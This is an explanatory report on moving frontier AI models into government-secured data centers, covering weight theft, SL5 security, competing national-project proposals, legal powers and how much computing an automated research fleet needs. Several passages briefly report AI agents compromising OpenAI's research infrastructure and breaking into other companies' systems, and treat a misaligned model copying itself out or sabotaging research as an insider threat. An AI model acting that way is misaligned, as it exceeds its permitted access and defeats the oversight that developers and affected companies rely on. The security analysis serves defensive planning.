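# Whether government-secured computing facilities could run automated AI research at scale

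## Why the strongest model might move into a government-secured facility

A government-secured computing facility is a data center that a state owns, approves for secret work, leases land for or helps a company defend. Officials and researchers in the United States have discussed moving the most capable AI models into such facilities so that foreign states cannot steal them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) sets out the security that a "Manhattan Project for AI" would need (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do all cognitive work). In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to protect frontier models, the most capable of their day, and the data centers they depend on from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Developers now use these models for a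 growing share of their own research, so a facility that took one in would have to run it in very many sessions at once, every day, as well as store it.

### What a thief gains from a copy

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training on a massive body of data. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model. Running the model is called inference, and each session working on one task is called an instance. A group of AI chips with the weights in memory can serve many instances at once. To serve more, the developer loads another copy of the weights onto another group of chips.

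The research organization RAND (2024) focused on protecting the weights because they are the product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive: the chips, the data and the developer's methods. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, RAND cited thousands of GPU-years of computation and a reported training cost of $78 million. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's calculations, and computers for inference, meaning running the model. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since many employees must know it and an engineer can memorize it. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nobody can reverse a leak of the weights, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its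 time had leaked.

The low price of inference matters most to a thief who wants answers to a few questions. A state that wanted to use stolen weights as a research workforce would also need a great many chips, so theft is most useful to a rival that already has large data centers. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that the highest level of protection would be needed for projects facing that kind of adversary, a highly capable state with its own AI program, such as China.

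### Security Level 5 and its attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. These range from ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, to bribery, tampered hardware, signals that leak from electronic equipment, and armed break-in. The team sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. Security Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs and scattershot attacks. A system at Security Level 5, or SL5, could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

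In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for reaching that level. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. These people can also use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades.

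The budget figure probably understates the threat. RAND pointed out that a state reuses its tools and footholds, so each additional operation costs much less than the full price. Such an operation would also use several methods at once. AI Frontiers describes hackers attacking the network while spies recruit employees, a logistics team plants flaws in the hardware, and specialists study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model.

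*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of its project, states that the industry's best current practice falls short of SL5. The group thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research has become automated. It has an interest in saying so, since its purpose is to close that gap, but senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard.

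### How much of the research the models already do

Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research and development as a primary use case for SL5. They argue that at that stage a frontier model is worth more to its owner as an internal researcher than as a product, because it helps build its successor faster. This gives a rival state a stronger motive to steal or sabotage the model.

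Developers are partway to that point. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level. Claude took on most of the coding earlier. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

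OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that this system would set its own research questions. Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor.

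People still direct most of this work. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Hours of agent time are also a poor measure of progress, as OpenAI concedes.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the estimate's limits. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how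 the benchmarks are analyzed, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figure. It seems safe to rely on the finding that progress sped up, but not on the estimate of how much, which planners would want to know because they must order chips and power years ahead.

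### Guarding a model that works all day

A research model is easier to isolate from attackers than a commercial one. RAND assumed in 2024 that developers had to keep their models online for customers, which limits how far the models can be isolated. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. A model that works only for its developer's researchers does not need that connection, so its owner can put it on an air-gapped network, one with no link to the outside.

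The difficulty is the number of machines. Every chip that runs the model has to hold some or all of the weights, so the guarded area must be large enough for all the chips that run the model for research. Thiergart and colleagues would put these chips in "weight enclaves", closed zones inside the air-gapped network where only approved and signed code may run. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. The experiments that the models design also need chips, and would run outside the enclaves but still on the air-gapped network.

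A large fleet's output also makes the weights harder to protect. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender because a file that large is slow to move and its transfer is easy to notice. Thiergart and colleagues build on this with a physical cap on the data that can leave an enclave. A working fleet, however, has a lot of legitimate output. If the weights fill one terabyte and each instance writes 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a thousand instances would need 58 days to write as much data as the weights contain, and a hundred thousand would need about 14 hours. These numbers are illustrative and assume the worst case, in which an attacker takes over the entire channel and nobody compresses or screens the text. But a cap loose enough for a very large fleet to work gives much less protection than a cap set for a small fleet.

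The model itself may be a threat. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service on which it trained them.

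The staff are less of an obstacle than one might expect. Nevo thinks SL5 does not require a whole company to work inside a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, the type of room or building in which the US government handles its most closely held secrets). Most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would fall on small groups and spare most researchers. The computing fleet would still be the same size.

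OpenAI has published one small piece of evidence about what happens when a secure environment cannot handle all the work. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company began to require that Astra run in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers had apparently moved their work to models that the new rules did not cover. The figures cover a single week of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), just after a shutdown and a pause, so they cannot establish the long-term effects of such a requirement. Still, they suggest how a secure facility could fail without any theft: if it is too small or too awkward to use, researchers do more of their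 work outside it with other models and less with the strongest one.

### Four types of facility

The government can contribute five things that a company finds hard or impossible to get alone: land, guards, security clearances for staff, intelligence on threats, and accreditation, which is formal approval to handle protected information. The four types of facility differ in how many of these they include.

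| Type | Who owns the data center | What the government adds |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned classified facility | The state | All five, along with the building itself |
| Classified cloud region | A company | Clearances and accreditation for secret data, with threat intelligence where agencies share it |
| Federal-land campus | A company | Land; the rest only by separate agreement |
| Privately owned hardened facility | A developer or cloud company | Threat intelligence and help with vetting staff; guards or accreditation if both sides want them |

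The machine room of a nuclear weapons laboratory is a government-owned classified facility. Classified cloud regions are a growing business. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for secret nuclear data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan from the following month, under which CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers that hold SCIF accreditation.

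A federal-land campus is a commercial data center on ground that the government leases to a company, and it can operate without any approval for secret work. The lease determines who may build there, but it doesn't provide for vetting the technicians, cutting the network's outside links or checking the hardware for tampering, all of which are needed to defend against the SL5 attacker.

State ownership doesn't guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Approval to handle secret data is also not the same as meeting SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet mapped the Defense Department's requirements for secret cloud systems onto their own, and they expect that SL5 may require an updated version of the government's SCIF rules, with additions for AI data centers.

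Their draft comes closest to describing the privately owned hardened facility. The company's own security chief approves the site, and the company's vetting tiers replace government clearances. They leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against this attacker or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority. That uncertainty is one of the two strongest reasons to involve the government at all. The other is that RAND's list of attacks includes military takeover, which a company can do little to defend against on its own.

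Whichever type a developer or government chooses, someone has to supply trusted chips for the fleet and its experiments, power to run them, a hardened building, and cleared staff to operate it. This takes time. The SL5 Task Force is working toward 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is fifteen months away.

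## The proposals, and who would own and control the facilities

In 2024, American writers and officials began publishing plans for guarded AI facilities. Under the most ambitious plans, the government would take charge of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Under others, developers would keep control of their models and accept government protection, or the government would secure data centers only for its own agencies. Only some of these facilities could accommodate a developer's automated AI research.

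### A national project to build superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the largest of these efforts in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagines them with a trillion-dollar computing cluster and a hundred million AI systems that automate AI research. The government would guard the data centers, and the researchers would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

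Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not literal nationalization. He suggests that cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. Private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished weapon. He concedes that, by that standard, his project would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands.

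Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI-related goods its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of other defense orders. The commission gave no figure for computing and no design for a secure site.

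In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) propose a new data center with security designed in from the start. The two brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured data centers with former special forces operators. They warned in April 2025 that the country might have to start building a gigawatt-scale secure data center within months. They expected millions of AI agents to take over AI research soon, so the site would have to have room to run them.

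Their findings also explain why speed and security conflict. American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving that production to the United States would take years, so a project that starts quickly has to use parts its builders cannot fully trust. Harris and Harris also claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. They base this largely on unnamed insiders, though they also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

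### Protection without a merger

Developers could get government help without joining a national project. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a rebuilding.tech paper by Tim Fist of the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes that the government pick regions, some on federal land, where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, give the builders priority for scarce equipment and lend money for new types of power plants. In return, the companies would commit to defenses against state attackers. Federal agencies would help with threat advice, background checks, guarded shipments and mock attacks.

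Fist justifies the trade by arguing that a developer that pays for this level of security may fall behind rivals that do not. He writes mostly about clusters for training models. A 5-gigawatt site could also run automated AI research at a large scale, but the company would decide how to divide the chips between training and research.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a much smaller start. The government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then set up pilot sites that can run models but not pretrain them (pretraining is the long first stage of training). The pilots would test equipment, train staff and serve government clients. In an emergency, they would also house any model found to be critical only after its developer had trained it. The Defense or Energy Department would then lead construction of full-scale SL5 sites for tens of billions of dollars.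 At the same price per chip, that would buy less than a tenth as many chips as Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster.

The emergency shelter is the part of Nevo's plan most relevant to automated research. As a small pilot, it could protect the weights of a model that had been doing a developer's research, but it could not run nearly as many instances as the developer had been running. The rest of the research would have to slow down or move to weaker models outside the shelter, as apparently happened at OpenAI.

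The Trump administration has made the narrowest of these ideas official policy. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. It directs agencies to write technical standards for sites that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, and to adopt classified computing for AI work. Developers could use the standards for their own data centers, but the plan does not offer them space in the government's.

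| Proposal | Computing | Ownership | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar cluster | Joint venture or defense contractors | Automated research on superintelligence |
| US-China Commission | No figure | Companies under multiyear contracts | Development of AGI |
| Harris and Harris | About a gigawatt or more | Nationalization or contracts, as options | Development of superintelligence, with automated research |
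| Fist | Clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | Companies | Mainly training; a research fleet would fit |
| Nevo, pilot sites | Small | Government funds or runs them | Government clients and emergencies |
| Nevo, full-scale sites | Tens of billions of dollars' worth | Government owns, partners operate | Frontier models at SL5 |
| AI Action Plan | No figure | Not specified | Military and intelligence agencies |

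### Contracts, leases and government-owned sites

A contract is the most flexible legal route, and either side can refuse to sign it. The developer keeps its model and agrees to run it at a specified site, with specified protections, for a price. If the work is classified, the company needs a security clearance from the government, which can rule out developers with foreign owners.

Under a lease, the government's leverage depends on how much the company wants what the government offers. Fist thought President Biden's order opening federal land to AI data centers required too little security, so he proposed attaching stricter conditions to federal loans and other help, citing the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, as a precedent. The bargain should appeal to a company that is short of land, permits or electricity, but a developer that can get these elsewhere has little reason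 to accept costly conditions.

Nevo favors a third arrangement for his full-scale sites, which the Energy Department's national laboratories already use. The government owns the site, and a contractor hires the staff and runs the work. This would let the government provide guards and accreditation while industry engineers operate the machines.

The national laboratories are an imperfect model because their contractors work on the government's programs, while a developer's fleet works on the developer's next product. The agreement would have to specify who owns a new model that the fleet designs in the facility, and whether the company may take it out and sell it. Aschenbrenner would reserve military uses for the government and let companies pursue civilian ones once "the initial peril" had passed, but a company that needs this year's sales to pay for next year's chips might not be able to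 wait.

### What a priority order can do

If a company will not agree, the government can try to compel it. Its main tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) groups the law's powers by how much they require of a company.

The government's everyday power is the priority order. The government marks a contract as necessary for national defense, and the supplier must fill it ahead of its other orders. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 200. If the government places a priority order for ten more, the factory makes those ten first. Its output doesn't increase, so its other customers wait about five weeks longer.

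Priority orders could save a secure data center years of waiting. When Fist wrote, buyers waited one to two years for a large transformer, and GE Vernova, the biggest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. He would use priority orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for materials such as the special steel inside transformers. A separate part of the law provides loans that can add capacity, but more slowly.

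Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse a priority order for an item it does not sell or a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A priority order also cannot grant a technician a security clearance or accredit a building.

The act also gives the president stronger powers. He can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. During the Korean War, the government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein relies on, found that the government has barely used it since. Some agencies believe they can force a company to make a product it does not normally offer. Baker thinks Congress would have had to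 grant that power clearly, and the Supreme Court has recently been hostile to agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording.

Nobody has tested whether the government could use these powers to move a developer's research fleet into a federal facility. Government lawyers could argue that the model would be the same in a different building, and that the word "facilities" in the law covers the move. The developer could answer that it sells access to its models but has never sold its internal research. A priority order seems a poor fit for work that has no customer. The government could more plausibly use one to get chips for its own site, and then persuade the developer to move its research there.

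The law was also due to expire in September 2026, according to Rozenshtein, writing that February. By mid-September the date had moved to December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Data centers take longer to build than these extensions last, so a plan that relies on the act also relies on Congress to keep renewing it.

### When a developer refuses the terms

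Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over consent in 2026. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave him three days to accept, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on February 26. The February dates are from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

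The government never invoked the DPA. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to do so and had instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March the department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* points out that officials had contradicted themselves within a week by treating the same technology as both indispensable to national defense and a threat to it.

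A federal judge in California found during the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a different legal provision, sided with the Pentagon two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from performing military functions. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

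For now, the Pentagon has a court-approved way to exclude a developer but no proven way to compel one to take part. This complicates any plan that needs the strongest models inside a military facility. As long as the exclusion stands, the Pentagon is unlikely to host Claude, one of the leading models in automated research.

Supporters of secure facilities can fairly reply that the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. A site that only guarded a developer's own research need not raise that question, and the government could agree to protect the model without any right to use it. Such an agreement seems workable at a company's own hardened site. It seems less likely where the government has paid tens of billions of dollars for the building and owns the machines, since officials would probably want access to the model in return. Each side would then have reason to worry about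 what the other might change in the model.

### Who would command the fleet

A national project would put the strongest AI models under the same authority as the armed forces. Aschenbrenner thinks this is safer than company control, because a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government, while courts, elections and military norms have restrained the state for centuries. He would involve Congress and require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. Harris and Harris are less confident in the existing checks, which were not designed for this much concentrated power. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology alone.

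The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, rejects central management and state ownership of AI. Thierer observes that every revolution in information technology has brought calls for political control in the name of safety or security. Earlier false alarms are a reason to be suspicious of the current calls, but they don't prove that the current calls are wrong.

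A more serious problem is that Aschenbrenner's own argument undermines one of the restraints he counts on, which is that generals refuse illegal orders. He says a chief executive could seize power without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president whose project ran mostly on AI. Preserving the restraint would require models that can refuse orders, and the Pentagon has just won a case in which it called such refusals a potential security risk.

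Leaving the models with a few companies concentrates power too. Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership for this reason in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, saying that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Fist's proposal would partly address the problem, since several developers could accept government protection and still compete as separate companies. But this would duplicate security work, because every site needs its own guards, cleared technicians and inspections.

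### Secrecy and the pace of research

Secrecy can slow research because vetting shrinks the pool of people who may work on a project, closed rooms make results harder to share, and an air gap cuts researchers off from outside software and data. Harris and Harris answer that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its laboratories, because rivals steal what the laboratories discover. The strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly spies have penetrated the laboratories, which is the hardest part of their report to verify.

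Nevo makes a more modest proposal, in which the government would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require their use, so that research can continue at full speed in the meantime. This works well for software and vetting procedures but less well for buildings, because someone has to pay for a large secure site years before anyone knows whether the country needs it.

An AI instance needs no security clearance, and thousands of instances on one closed network can share results freely, so security delays would fall mainly on the people who direct them. But if few of these people can enter the secure area, the instances may spend much of their time waiting for instructions.

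### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner presents his project as a forecast, and he is almost certain of it. His main analogy is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress went within weeks from inattention to spending more than a tenth of the country's annual output. He expects a similar awakening once AI does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own.

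By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The government's response was mild. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

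None of the published commitments concerns where a model must run. In December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of 2026 they are to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board-level review. The closest thing to a federal policy on location is still the June order to protect frontier models and their data centers, which does not require anyone to move.

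The public record may be incomplete. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was discussing secret safety measures with the companies. A White House task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, with findings expected in early 2027, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The task force could recommend secure facilities.

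There are also reasons to doubt the comparison with the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that no companies were selling atomic bombs in 1941, whereas AI developers have customers, investors and political allies in Washington. A forced merger would have to overcome opposition from all of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump.

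None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, whose window runs to 2028. Public opinion could also push the government toward firmer control. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But government action could take years. In Aschenbrenner's own history of the Manhattan Project, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A delay of that length starting now would run into 2029, about a year after OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher.

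## How much computing an automated research fleet needs

Aschenbrenner sizes his project in dollars and AI systems, while Fist and the Harris brothers use gigawatts. The most useful common unit is IT power, the electricity the computers themselves draw, measured in megawatts (MW). Builders and utilities already plan in megawatts, and a site's power supply stays roughly the same when its owner swaps old chips for new ones. The number of AI instances a megawatt supports is much less stable. Even for current chips, estimates from the available evidence differ by a factor of hundreds.

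### From megawatts to instances

The number of instances that a site can run at once is

N = (P / p) × (T / r)

The number of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) is P/p, where P is the site's IT power and p is the power that one accelerator draws, including its share of the server and network. Each accelerator runs T/r instances, where T is the number of tokens per second it generates across all the requests it is serving, and r is the number of tokens per second that each instance generates.

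If p is 2 kilowatts, a 100 MW site can power 50,000 accelerators. If T is 1,000 and r is 100, each accelerator serves ten instances, so the site runs 500,000 instances. A very large model might cut T to 100, which would leave one instance per accelerator, or 50,000 in total.

| IT power | Accelerators | Instances if T = 1,000 | Instances if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
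| 100 MW | 50,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 GW | 500,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |

T is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on the model, the length of the text and the speed each instance needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. For each new token, the rack has to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One reading serves every request in the batch, so a larger batch divides that time among more requests. But the rack also has to read each request's own cache, a stored record of the text so far.

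For a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, reading memory takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the calculations take 1.5B milliseconds. The rack can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. Up to about 870 requests, a bigger batch increases the rack's output per second. Beyond that, output stops rising and each request takes longer. Real systems fall short of this ideal. After calibrating its model against 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the rack would produce 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip.

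A chip can serve far fewer users when the texts are longer. Epoch AI applied the same method to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, assuming that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. The average chip could serve about 170 users with 8,000 tokens of input, about 50 with 25,000, and about four with 128,000. Research agents work on long tasks and often carry more than 100,000 tokens, but the last figure is probably too low for them because the calculation has the chips process every input from scratch. An agent sends back mostly the same text at each turn, so the system can reuse cached results from earlier turns.

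### What the benchmarks measured

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) supports the assumed value of p. It puts server power at 1,944 watts per GB300 chip and adds a typical 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. A 100 MW site would therefore hold about 45,000 of these chips.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures T / r directly. It replays recorded sessions in which AI agents fixed problems in public code, adding agents until the replies become too slow. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens, and a short pause stands in for the time the agents' tools take to run.

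NVIDIA reports that one GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, served 57.5 agents at the lowest speed tier. The older H200 served 1.4. The comparison favors the newer chip because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200. The speed of that tier is also unclear, since it is 30 tokens per second in NVIDIA's account but 20 in the benchmark's own announcement.

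NVIDIA converts its result into 61,400 agents per megawatt, counting only the power used by the chip and its memory. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the figure is about 26,000, so 100 MW would run 2.6 million agents. That is five times the number in the worked example, mostly because each agent writes more slowly. At 30 tokens per second each, the 57.5 agents on a chip produce about 1,700 tokens per second, not far from the assumed 1,000. The total throughput that the benchmark now reports cannot be used as T because it includes input tokens, even those fetched from cache (Artificial Analysis, *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*).

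A second benchmark, *AgentX*, gives similar numbers with longer texts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed sessions that staff at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had run with Anthropic's coding agent, with a median input of 88,000 tokens. In one run on the DeepSeek model, eight NVIDIA B300 chips served 384 agents, or 48 per chip. Eight B200 chips, which have two-thirds of the memory, served 196 and had to fetch much more of the cache from slower memory outside the chips. These runs illustrate how the systems use memory and did not require a minimum speed, so they are only a rough check.

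Neither result is for a model like those that would need a secure facility. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe are of similar size. Kimi K3 does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server. Developers disclose little about how their best models work, so any estimate of the computing needed to serve one is a guess. If it takes ten times as much computing as serving DeepSeek, a GB300 would run about six agents and a 100 MW site about 260,000.

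Newer chips will raise these numbers. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on its next system, Vera Rubin, at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result, which applies to one fast setting. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates more broadly that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

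### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's figures for its own staff suggest far fewer agents per megawatt. OpenAI reported that the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August 2026, at customer prices, and that the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940, because the top tenth adds at least $700 to it and the next 40% adds at least $240.

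Chip rental prices allow a rough conversion from spending to power. A GB300 cost about $3.96 an hour in an August 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites. If OpenAI's prices only covered chip rental, 1,000 researchers spending $940 each a day would pay for about 9,900 of these chips running around the clock, which would draw 22 MW. But the prices include a profit, and with a gross margin of 40% to 80%, the range that Epoch AI considers for Anthropic, the load falls to between 4 and 13 MW.

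At 3.1 eight-hour agent days per day of human labor, about one agent was running for each researcher at any moment. So 4 to 13 MW supported about 1,000 agents, or 80 to 240 per megawatt, compared with the benchmark figure of 26,000 per megawatt.

OpenAI's model may be much more expensive to run than DeepSeek's, and its agents may work faster or keep more text in context. The count of agent hours may also leave out helpers that an agent launches, even though the spending includes their tokens. Customer prices could be a poor guide to OpenAI's costs, especially for cached text. The calculation is too crude to separate these causes and could be off by a factor of several. It still seems a better guide to what a developer's researchers would use than a benchmark on a smaller model, and a secure site planned from the benchmark alone could have far too little computing.

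Demand is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their spending on coding agents about every month. Three more doublings from August's level would bring the load to between 35 and 105 MW per 1,000 researchers, if costs stayed in line with prices. That pace cannot last long, because the supply of chips grows much more slowly.

Published estimates of how many instances a developer could run vary even more. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing. If those copies also use 6% of the 10 GW of power he projects for the company, they would need 600 MW. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to run 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a range of 400,000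 to 300 million. One instance does not necessarily match one digital worker in output, because GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and generating that many at 30 tokens per second takes about one to nine hours.

### Experiments and training runs

Agents' experiments can need more accelerators than the agents themselves. If 10,000 instances each used an eight-chip server a tenth of the time, their experiments would occupy 8,000 chips on average and draw 18 MW. Running the instances themselves would take about 4 MW at a tenth of the benchmark rate. The agents also need ordinary processors to run their code, a step that the benchmarks replace with a pause.

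Dean forecasts a similar imbalance for 2027. He expects a leading company to spend 5% to 10% of its computing on running its AI researchers and 35% on their experiments, which is 3.5 to 7 MW for experiments for every megawatt used to run agents. Another 20% goes to generating training data, and the rest goes to training runs and customers. Dean considers these shares much more speculative than his projections of chip supply, because he wrote them for the AI 2027 scenario, which assumes rapid progress. OpenAI's experience still gives the forecast some support. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though agents don't fully explain the record because OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown a lot. OpenAI thinks computing may become a tighter limit on research as other bottlenecks ease.

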